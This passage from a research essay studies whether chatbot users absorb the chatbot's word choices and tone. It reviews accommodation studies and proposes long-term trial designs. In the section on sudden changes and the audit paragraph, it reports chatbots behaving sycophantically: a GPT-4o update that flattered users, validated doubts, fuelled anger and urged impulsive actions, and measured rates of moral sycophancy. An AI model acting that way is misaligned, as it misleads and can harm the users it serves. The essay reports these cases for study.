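By this measure, users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to one another. Negations were an exception. ChatGPT users scored .081 on them, while people in the human conversations scored about zero. In all eight languages, ChatGPT adapted more than its users did. Users' scores for function words ranged from .016 in Chinese to .052 in Italian, and ChatGPT's ranged from .048 in Portuguese to .135 in Italian.

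The score depends on message length, which makes the comparison between ChatGPT and its users less clear. Suppose a noun occurs in 1 percent of users' messages, in 3 percent of ChatGPT's longer replies, and in both the message and the reply in 0.5 percent of exchanges. ChatGPT then uses the noun in half of its replies to messages that contain it, so its score is .50 − .03 = .47. Users write it after a sixth of the replies that contain it, so their score is .17 − .01 = .16. These scores are close to the real ones, even though the statistical link in the example is the same in both directions.

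Length also affects the comparison with human conversations. An exchange in the English WildChat sample averages about 430 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 28 in the everyday dialogues and 40 in the technical ones. A long reply contains almost every kind of function word. If 95 percent of ChatGPT's replies contain an article, users can't score above .05 for articles, even if they use articles only right after ChatGPT has used one. So users may adapt more to ChatGPT than to people and still not score higher.

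Other features of the measure exaggerate accommodation. As in the single-session studies, a shared topic leads the user and the chatbot to use the same words, and the chatbot may have picked up a word from the user first.

There is separate evidence that language models copy their partners' wording. An earlier study, *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025), compared replies from 16 models with the replies people had written at the same points in existing dialogues. In 79 percent of the comparisons, the models reused significantly more of the previous speaker's words than the humans did. Models trained to follow instructions generally copied less than models without that training.

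This copying could weaken a chatbot's influence on style. A blunt user who gets blunter replies sees less of the chatbot's usual style, so exposure varies between users. In a trial with a warm and a cool chatbot, both might drift towards each participant's style and so become more alike. The experimenters would have to measure how much of the assigned style each participant actually encountered.

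*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that speakers align their vocabulary more when they believe their partner is a computer. They may do this because they doubt that a computer will understand other words. Blevins suggests that this difference disappears once a model writes fluently enough. The NAVI experiment found no overall convergence in style, but it could have missed a small effect.

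If accommodation accumulated quickly, users' scores might rise during a conversation. Blevins ran 32 tests for trends over time, one for each combination of speaker (user or ChatGPT), word type (function words or nouns) and language (eight in total). Ten trends were significant, more than the one or two expected by chance, but they went in different directions. With function words, for example, users and ChatGPT both adapted more over time in Russian and less in Portuguese.

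A flat score means that users respond about as strongly to the tenth reply as to the second, so their responses could still add up. Blevins mentions a study of 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o, in which Chen and colleagues compared users' language with that of their own chatbot and of chatbots in other conversations. Users' personal pronouns became more similar to their own chatbot's as the conversation went on, but other features did not.

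### From accommodation to habit

Accommodation counts as carry-over only if it lasts beyond the conversation. Yakura and colleagues tested this with 496 people who played a picture game with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. In each of 12 rounds, the chatbot described one of six pictures, and the participant identified it and then described it aloud. The chatbot always used the same randomly assigned word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup" or "fix" and "repair".

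During the game, participants used the chatbot's word 61 percent of the time and the alternative 17 percent of the time. They then spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles before describing new pictures without the chatbot. They still used its word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

This is an unusually clean test of style because "mug" and "cup" identify the same object and participants were randomly assigned to encounter one or the other. It shows that people can carry a chatbot's word choices into speech without any script. But participants had also said the words aloud, which may have strengthened the habit. They described the new pictures for a future player of the same game, so they had good reason to keep the labels that had already worked. Choosing between two familiar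 words is also easier than taking up a rare one like "delve".

Over three minutes, the difference between the two words fell from 44 to 36 percentage points, so about 82 percent of it remained. This interval is too short to predict how much would remain the next day. If the effect kept shrinking by 18 percent every three minutes, only 2 percent would remain after an hour, but forgetting usually slows down, and the effect might last much longer for a word that someone encounters again every day. Testing the same people a day and a week later would give a far better estimate of ρ, the share of an effect that survives until the next session.

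Research on accents has followed speakers for longer. In *The medium-term dynamics of accents on reality television*, Sonderegger, Bane and Graff (2017) tracked five features of pronunciation in recordings of twelve contestants on the British programme *Big Brother*, who lived together in a closed house for up to three months. Pronunciation often fluctuated widely from day to day, but changes that continued over weeks or months occurred in only a minority of cases, and there was little sign that the contestants' accents converged.

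If vocabulary behaves the same way, strong accommodation in a single conversation is a poor predictor of how a person will speak three months later. Vocabulary may change more easily than pronunciation, since adults learn new words throughout their lives but mostly keep their accents. The contestants also influenced one another in many directions, while a chatbot has its own recurring style.

Television comes closer to this one-sided influence. In *Television can also be a factor in language change*, Stuart-Smith, Pryce and colleagues (2013) studied the spread of two pronunciations associated with London among working-class teenagers in Glasgow. One was "f" for "th", as in "fink" for "think". Teenagers strongly engaged with *EastEnders*, a soap opera set in London, used these pronunciations more. Contact with people from elsewhere and the teenagers' own social groups were also factors.

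The researchers did not randomly assign anyone to watch *EastEnders*, and teenagers who already liked London speech may have been drawn to it. Still, the link suggests that involvement may matter more than the amount of exposure. Someone who confides in a chatbot might then pick up more of its phrasing than someone who spends just as long using it to format spreadsheets.

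## Designs that could reach months and whole populations

A year-long trial that holds content fixed can still miss much of a style's effect on a population because of spillover. Suppose a warm chatbot shifts its users' unassisted writing by 0.2 SD, and their colleagues in the control group pick up 60 percent of that shift. The control group then moves by 0.12 SD, so the measured difference is only 0.08 SD.

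By the formula given earlier, detecting a difference of 0.08 SD takes about 2,450 people per group, compared with 392 for the full effect. A trial with 392 per group would have about a 20 percent chance of detecting the difference, even though everyone in the building had changed. A larger trial would measure the difference more precisely, but it still wouldn't measure the effect on the population.

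### Randomizing whole workplaces

One solution is to assign the same style to everyone in a workplace or school, so that spillover within it adds to the measured effect. The cost is that colleagues resemble one another, so each extra person provides less new information. The required number of people grows by a factor called the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of people in each workplace and r is the correlation between people in the same workplace. With 200 people and a correlation of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.02 = 4.98. Detecting 0.2 SD then takes 392 × 4.98, or about 1,950 people in each arm of the trial, which is ten workplaces.

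That is fewer people than the 2,450 in the individual trial, and the measured effect is the full 0.2 SD. But if spillover were only 10 percent, an individual trial would need about 485 people per group and would be much cheaper.

Using larger workplaces hardly helps, because a trial with 1,000 people in each would still need eight or nine per arm. Detecting a smaller effect of 0.05 SD would take nearly 160 workplaces per arm, with 200 people in each. When an arm has only ten workplaces, layoffs at one of them can also distort the result.

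Researchers can measure spillover by varying how many people in a workplace get the warm chatbot. If half the staff get it in some workplaces and nobody does in others, people using the plain chatbot in the two kinds of workplace differ only in whether any of their colleagues use the warm one. This design misses any influence from outside the workplace, for example through customers or the news.

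### Keeping a random group on one style

A company that changes its chatbot's default style can keep a random group of users on the old one. This long-term holdout is an ordinary randomized trial with a very large sample. On 22 January 2026, for example, OpenAI changed GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt to make the model more conversational, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The company could have left 100,000 randomly chosen users on the old prompt for a year and compared them with 100,000 users on the new one. That comparison would have detected a difference as small as 0.013 standard deviations.

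Both groups would have to receive all updates unrelated to style at the same time, which is difficult. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT about four months after its release, and an instruction written for one model may produce a different style in the next. Someone would therefore have to measure the holdout's style regularly and adjust the prompts. Leaving people on an old model would also leave them with its errors, so the comparison would no longer isolate style.

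Spillover is worst in this design because the few people held out live among people who have the new style. Withholding the style from whole towns or universities would reduce spillover, but the design effect from clustering would make the estimates less precise.

The choice of outcomes matters as much as the assignment. Before releasing an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI tested it on a small number of users and tracked thumbs-up ratings, preferences between replies and usage. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that these users seemed to like the new version, which the company withdrew within days of its release. A year-long holdout that recorded only these reactions would show how long people kept liking a style. To find out whether the style had changed them, the company would have to invite random samples of both groups to write and speak without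 AI.

### Encouraging people to change a setting

When researchers can't assign a style, they can invite a random group of users to choose one. ChatGPT has suitable settings, including presets such as "Friendly", "Efficient" and "Candid" that the GPT-5.1 update added, according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025).

Suppose researchers send half of 20,000 volunteers a monthly reminder about "Efficient". A quarter of them use it, compared with 5 percent of the other half. If the two halves' unassisted emails differ by 0.04 SD a year later, the effect on the people whom the reminder persuaded is

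0.04/(0.25 − 0.05) = 0.2 SD.

This design needs a large sample because the response to the invitation is weak. Detecting a difference of 0.04 SD takes about 9,800 people in each half, 25 times as many as would be needed if everyone followed an assignment.

The calculation also assumes that the reminder affects writing only through the setting. A message that praises efficiency might make people write shorter emails even if they never change the setting. The other half should therefore get equally frequent reminders about something unrelated, such as the colour of the screen. Finally, the calculation assumes that the reminder doesn't put anyone off a setting they would otherwise have chosen.

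The result applies only to people who would change the setting if reminded but not otherwise. They may already dislike chatty replies, and if so, a company could not assume that a new default would affect everyone the same way. An "Efficient" reply may also leave out information, so researchers would have to compare the content of replies under each preset before attributing the effect to style.

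### Releasing a style in stages

If a company releases a new style in some places before others, the places still waiting serve as a comparison group. For example, one set of universities might get a warmer chatbot in January and another set in July. If encouraging phrases in students' unassisted writing rise between December and June from 10.0 to 11.5 per 1,000 words at the early universities and from 9.0 to 9.8 at the late ones, the estimated effect is 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7 phrases per 1,000 words. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes both the initial gap between the universities and any change they share. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that both sets would have changed by the same amount without the release.

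The best precedent is Facebook, which opened to US colleges one after another from February 2004. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined its arrival dates at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a national student health survey. After Facebook arrived, an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 SD, which they equate with a 2-percentage-point rise in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25 percent. The effect grew with the length of exposure, which was up to two and a half years.

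The estimate covers whole student bodies, including anyone affected through friends, so for this purpose it hardly matters that the survey had no question about whether students used Facebook. By September 2005, the first 100 colleges to get access had 86 users for every 100 undergraduates.

Facebook opened to more selective colleges first, and their students already had worse mental health. The design removes fixed differences like this one but not differences in trends, so Braghieri and colleagues looked for diverging trends before Facebook's arrival and allowed for steady divergence. They also compared students at the same college, in the same survey, who had been exposed for different lengths of time.

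Slow effects can also bias the estimate, because the early universities are still changing when they are compared with the late ones. Suppose a style shifts students by 0.10 SD in its first six months and by a further 0.06 SD in the next six. Between July and December, the late universities change by 0.10 SD and the early ones by 0.06 SD, so an analyst who used the early universities as the comparison group would find an effect of 0.04 SD instead of 0.10. Standard methods for staggered releases can include such comparisons without the analyst noticing. Newer methods avoid them, and Braghieri and colleagues obtained similar results with several of these methods.

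Chatbot companies already release updates in stages, but the stages are usually too close together to reveal slow effects. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI began giving paying users GPT-6 with Intelligent UI, which mixes text with visuals and interactive elements. Free users started to get Intelligent UI a day later, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. The two groups also got different models, so even with a longer gap, differences between them would have been hard to attribute to the interface.

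Mistral, a French AI company, began moving its users to a new interface in phases on 14 September 2026. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tested Mistral's chatbot daily through an account that moved about two weeks later. After the move, the chatbot's comments on presidential actions nearly tripled in length, and its average score for those actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50, although the prompts had not changed. Users in different phases therefore received different judgments as well as different styles.

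If each day of use adds 0.01 SD and 5 percent of the effect fades overnight, a one-week gap between groups produces a difference of 0.06 SD, while a six-month gap produces almost the full 0.2 SD at which the effect levels off. A company could still give everyone the new style but make an ordinary release a much better experiment by spreading it over a year and randomizing the order in which universities or regions receive it.

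### Paying people to stop

In the second Facebook precedent, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. Those who deactivated it reported higher wellbeing, spent more time with family and friends, and knew less about the news. They also used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

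The main sample consisted of people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and were willing to give it up for a month in exchange for $102. They knew what they were giving up, and their friends stayed on Facebook. The experiment therefore measured the effect of one person leaving, unlike the college study, which measured the effect of a whole community joining.

A chatbot version would have the same limitation. The fall in news knowledge shows why style is hard to isolate this way, since people who give up a chatbot lose its content as well as its style. The lasting drop in Facebook use points to a problem for any follow-up. If two groups use a chatbot for different amounts of time after a trial, later differences between them could reflect their current use as well as lasting effects of the trial.

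### Sudden changes in a chatbot's manner

Companies sometimes change a chatbot's manner for nearly everyone at once. This leaves no comparison group, but it provides a precise date. An interrupted time series uses the trend before that date to predict what would have happened afterwards:

y(t) = a + bt + cD(t) + d(t − T)D(t).

Here y(t) is the average outcome in week t, T is the week of the change, and D(t) is 0 before the change and 1 afterwards. The old trend starts at a and has slope b, c is the immediate jump, and d is the change in slope.

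If people absorb a chatbot's style slowly, their unassisted writing should show little or no jump when a new model is released, then change gradually and eventually level off. A large jump in published text during the first week more likely comes from text that the new model wrote. Comparing the new model's users with people who use a different company's chatbot would help rule out other events that week as the cause.

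The two best-known changes both involved ChatGPT in 2025. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published during the first change, reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The table shows how much else changed along with the style.

| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Switch to GPT-5, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Manner | More flattering | Less effusive, fewer emojis |
| Stance and facts | Validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions | Sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 to under 6 percent on test prompts; replies with web search were about 45 percent less likely to contain a factual error |
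| Other changes | New training signal from user ratings, changes to memory, fresher data | Automatic choice between models, new way of refusing requests, optional personalities, removal of older models |
| Time until OpenAI changed the manner again | About 3 days | 8 days |

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April, softened it with a new system prompt late on Sunday, and began restoring the old version on Monday. Under the same assumptions as before, three days of use would shift people by about 0.03 SD, and half of that would disappear within two weeks. In principle, the reversal helps distinguish a real effect, which should rise and then fall, from a long-term trend, which would continue. But the exposure was too short for a slow effect, and the update changed ChatGPT's stance as well as its tone.

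GPT-5 lasted longer but changed more. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) lists most of the differences in the table. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the system for choosing between models had broken for part of the first day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted by Simon Willison, 2025). Altman also announced that Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o. Subscribers who missed its manner could then go back to it, so comparing the two models' users would mean comparing people with different tastes. BGR's *AI Personality Changes* (2025) reports that OpenAI made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" on 15 August.

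Several teams have used the switch to GPT-5 as a natural experiment, mainly to study opinions of the new model. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,000 Reddit posts about chatbots and compared equal periods before and after each major release. After the GPT-5 release, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive posts fell by 3.5. The share of negative posts about OpenAI had been rising by about 0.12 points a week since late 2022. Even if the periods were 15 weeks long, that trend would explain less than 2 points of the increase.

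The change in opinion was abrupt, but it doesn't show that anyone's language or feelings towards other people had changed. The posts before and after the release also came from partly different people, and users angry about losing GPT-4o had more reason to post. *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025) found a smaller shift in comments, from 0.479 to 0.435 on a sentiment score (p = 0.031).

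*Large Language Lovers* (2026) used the equation above to separate the immediate reaction to GPT-5 from later changes in sentiment and topics in a Reddit community for people with AI partners. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) matched each review of the companion app Character AI to the version in use at the time. Either approach could test for carry-over if researchers analyzed samples of the same people's unassisted writing instead of their opinions about the chatbot.

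Smaller updates may isolate style better, but they come too close together. OpenAI's notes describe changes to the tone or format of ChatGPT's standard model on 22 January, 10 February, 3 March, 16 March and 28 May 2026. The first three gaps are three weeks or less, so an effect with a half-life of two weeks would still be building up when the next change arrived.

### Following the same people

Any before-and-after comparison can mislead if the population of users changes. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found this in two sets of chat logs, WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Copilot. The language of users' messages became more complex over time in both, but among people followed individually, complexity rose only in Bing Copilot, and by much less. Most of the trend came from new users with different habits.

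Panel analysis separates these explanations by measuring the same people repeatedly. A basic model is

y(i, t) = α(i) + δ(t) + βx(i, t) + error.

Here y(i, t) is person i's outcome in month t, and x(i, t) is that person's exposure. The term α(i) absorbs the person's stable traits, such as a cautious way of writing, and δ(t) absorbs changes that everyone shares. The coefficient β then depends only on whether a person's outcome changes more than other people's when that person's exposure changes. The table gives an invented example with hedges per 1,000 words.

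| Person | Minutes a day, March | Hedges, March | Minutes a day, April | Hedges, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light user | 10 | 6.0 | 10 | 6.2 |
| Light user who increases | 10 | 6.0 | 20 | 6.7 |
| Heavy user | 60 | 18.0 | 60 | 18.2 |

In March, the heavy user spends 50 more minutes with the chatbot than the light users and writes 12 more hedges, or 0.24 per extra minute. But the person who adds ten minutes in April gains only 0.5 more hedges than the other two, or 0.05 per added minute. Most of the March difference therefore came from differences between the people rather than from their time with the chatbot.

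Panel analysis can't remove causes that change over time. A new job, for example, might lead someone to use a chatbot more and also to write more cautiously. For a slow effect, the exposure variable x should reflect months of past use, because this month's minutes may have little influence by themselves. A long-time user who has reached the ceiling contributes almost nothing to the estimate of β.

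Switching chatbots may make users start varying how they phrase requests again. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) followed 246 WildChat users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. By the end of their time with GPT-3.5, their phrasing had almost stopped changing. After the move, it varied about as much as a new user's. But these users chose when to switch, and they may have done so when they were also inclined to try new phrasing.

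The companies' own records are far larger. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) tracked about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode for three months. People entered the study on a day when they were among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users. Automated classifiers labelled each conversation for cues such as affection or pet names, so no one had to read it. For each user with at least 14 days of use (roughly half the group), the researchers fitted a line to the daily share of conversations containing each cue.

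Most of these lines were flat or sloped downwards, so the average person's emotional use of ChatGPT was not growing quickly, even among heavy users. A small minority of lines rose, but a trial with a few hundred participants would include very few of those people. Researchers could also use the records to measure how often the chatbot actually used affectionate language with each person.

Each person's slope is hard to interpret on its own. If someone has five conversations a day for 14 days, each with a constant 10 percent chance of containing a cue, chance alone would typically make the fitted line rise or fall by about 12 percentage points. Some people would appear to be growing attached and others to be losing interest, even though nobody had changed. If people use more emotional language when they talk more, those who enter the sample on an unusually busy day are also likely to show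 a later decline.

Even if an upward slope were reliable, its cause would still be unknown. Phang and colleagues note that they couldn't separate the chatbot's influence from that of events in users' lives, and that ChatGPT did not collect basic information such as gender or earlier experience with AI. Nobody had randomly assigned a style. The records also cover only activity in the app, so they leave out conversations with friends and letters written without AI. They would be very valuable if linked to a holdout and to outside samples.

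### A 12-month protocol

A trial combining the most useful parts of these designs would recruit 36 workplaces, with about 200 volunteers each, and randomly assign 12 to each of three arms. Everyone in the first arm would get a warm chatbot, and everyone in the second would get a plain one. In each workplace in the third arm, a random half of the volunteers would get the warm chatbot and the rest the plain one. If 30 percent of participants drop out evenly, comparing the first two arms would give about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 SD. Comparing plain-chatbot users in the second and third arms would give only a rough estimate of spillover, because it too would reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 SD or more.

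All participants would use the same model, with one copy drafting each answer and another restyling it. The safest choice is an open-weight model on the researchers' own servers, since a commercial model can change without notice. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that two tests of GPT-5 through OpenAI's API, about two months apart, gave opposite results. If researchers have to rent a model, they can monitor the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) detected changes this way at several providers, including one in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service.

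Participants would probably keep using other chatbots at home, so the researchers should ask about this every month. If a quarter of their use was on other chatbots and the effect shrank in proportion, an effect of 0.2 SD would become 0.15 SD, and the trial would need nearly 80 percent more people to detect it.

Each month, raters would apply the content check described earlier to both chatbots' replies to 200 recorded messages. If 2 percent of replies contained a changed claim, the sample would have a 98 percent chance of including at least one. The raters would also score warmth, to check that the dose had not drifted. The audit has to use the same interface that participants use, because replies can differ between interfaces. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found moral sycophancy in 20 percent of ChatGPT-5.3's replies through the programming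 interface and in about 45 percent through the ordinary chat page.

| Time | Measurements |
|---|---|
| Before the start | Two sets of writing and speech samples, questionnaires |
| Months 1, 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12 | New samples and questionnaires |
| Every month | Content audit, warmth scores, use of other chatbots |
| End of month 12 | Everyone moves to the same neutral style |
| One week, one month and three months later | New samples and questionnaires |

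Participants would write their samples in a supervised room, on a computer without AI. They would all describe the same pictures and recount an ordinary event. The speech samples would be conversations with an interviewer who did not know which arm the participant was in. Each set should contain about 2,000 words. With only 500 words, chance variation in a feature that occurs ten times per 1,000 words would make an effect of 0.2 SD look like 0.16 SD.

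The main outcome, fixed in advance, would be the rate of warm phrases in unassisted writing. Other outcomes would include speech, loneliness, attachment to the chatbot and satisfaction with colleagues. The researchers would also compare the spread of each measure between arms. With about 1,700 people left in each arm, they could detect a fall of about 7 percent in the standard deviation. If the spread differs between workplaces, the fall would have to be somewhat larger for them to detect it.

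Style should not affect some outcomes, so a difference between arms on these could reveal a problem with the experiment. A difference on a test of facts that participants had asked the chatbots about would suggest that content had changed along with style. A difference in typing speed would suggest that the groups differed from the start or came to differ through dropout.

Uneven dropout could create a false effect. Suppose 20 percent leave the plain arm and 30 percent leave the warm one, and the extra leavers would have scored 0.5 SD below the others. Their departure alone would raise the warm arm's average by 0.06 SD. The team should therefore pay people for each set of measurements, whether or not they still use the chatbot, and analyse everyone in the arm they were randomly assigned to. It should also report how much the result would change under unfavourable assumptions about those who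 left.

The follow-up has to begin quickly. If 5 percent of the remaining effect fades each day, an effect of 0.2 SD falls to 0.14 after a week and 0.04 after a month. Measuring at both points would show whether the effect fades at that rate or has become a habit. Moving everyone to the same style at the end gives both arms the same later exposure, if both use the chatbot equally often.

Each employee would have to consent, even if the employer had already agreed to the trial. Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about experiments on emotional wellbeing and opt in to them. Volunteers would be told that the chatbots differ in manner and that this might affect them, but not which manner their own chatbot had or which phrases the researchers were counting. They could leave or change chatbots without their employer finding out, and an independent board could stop the trial if distress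 rose in one arm. The ethics review would also have to consider coworkers who had not volunteered, since they would encounter the style through those who had.

Employers should receive no individual results. The conversations would stay on a secure server, where outside researchers could run approved analyses and take away only summary figures. The prompts, audit results and analysis code would be public, so other teams could repeat the trial with another model or a different style.
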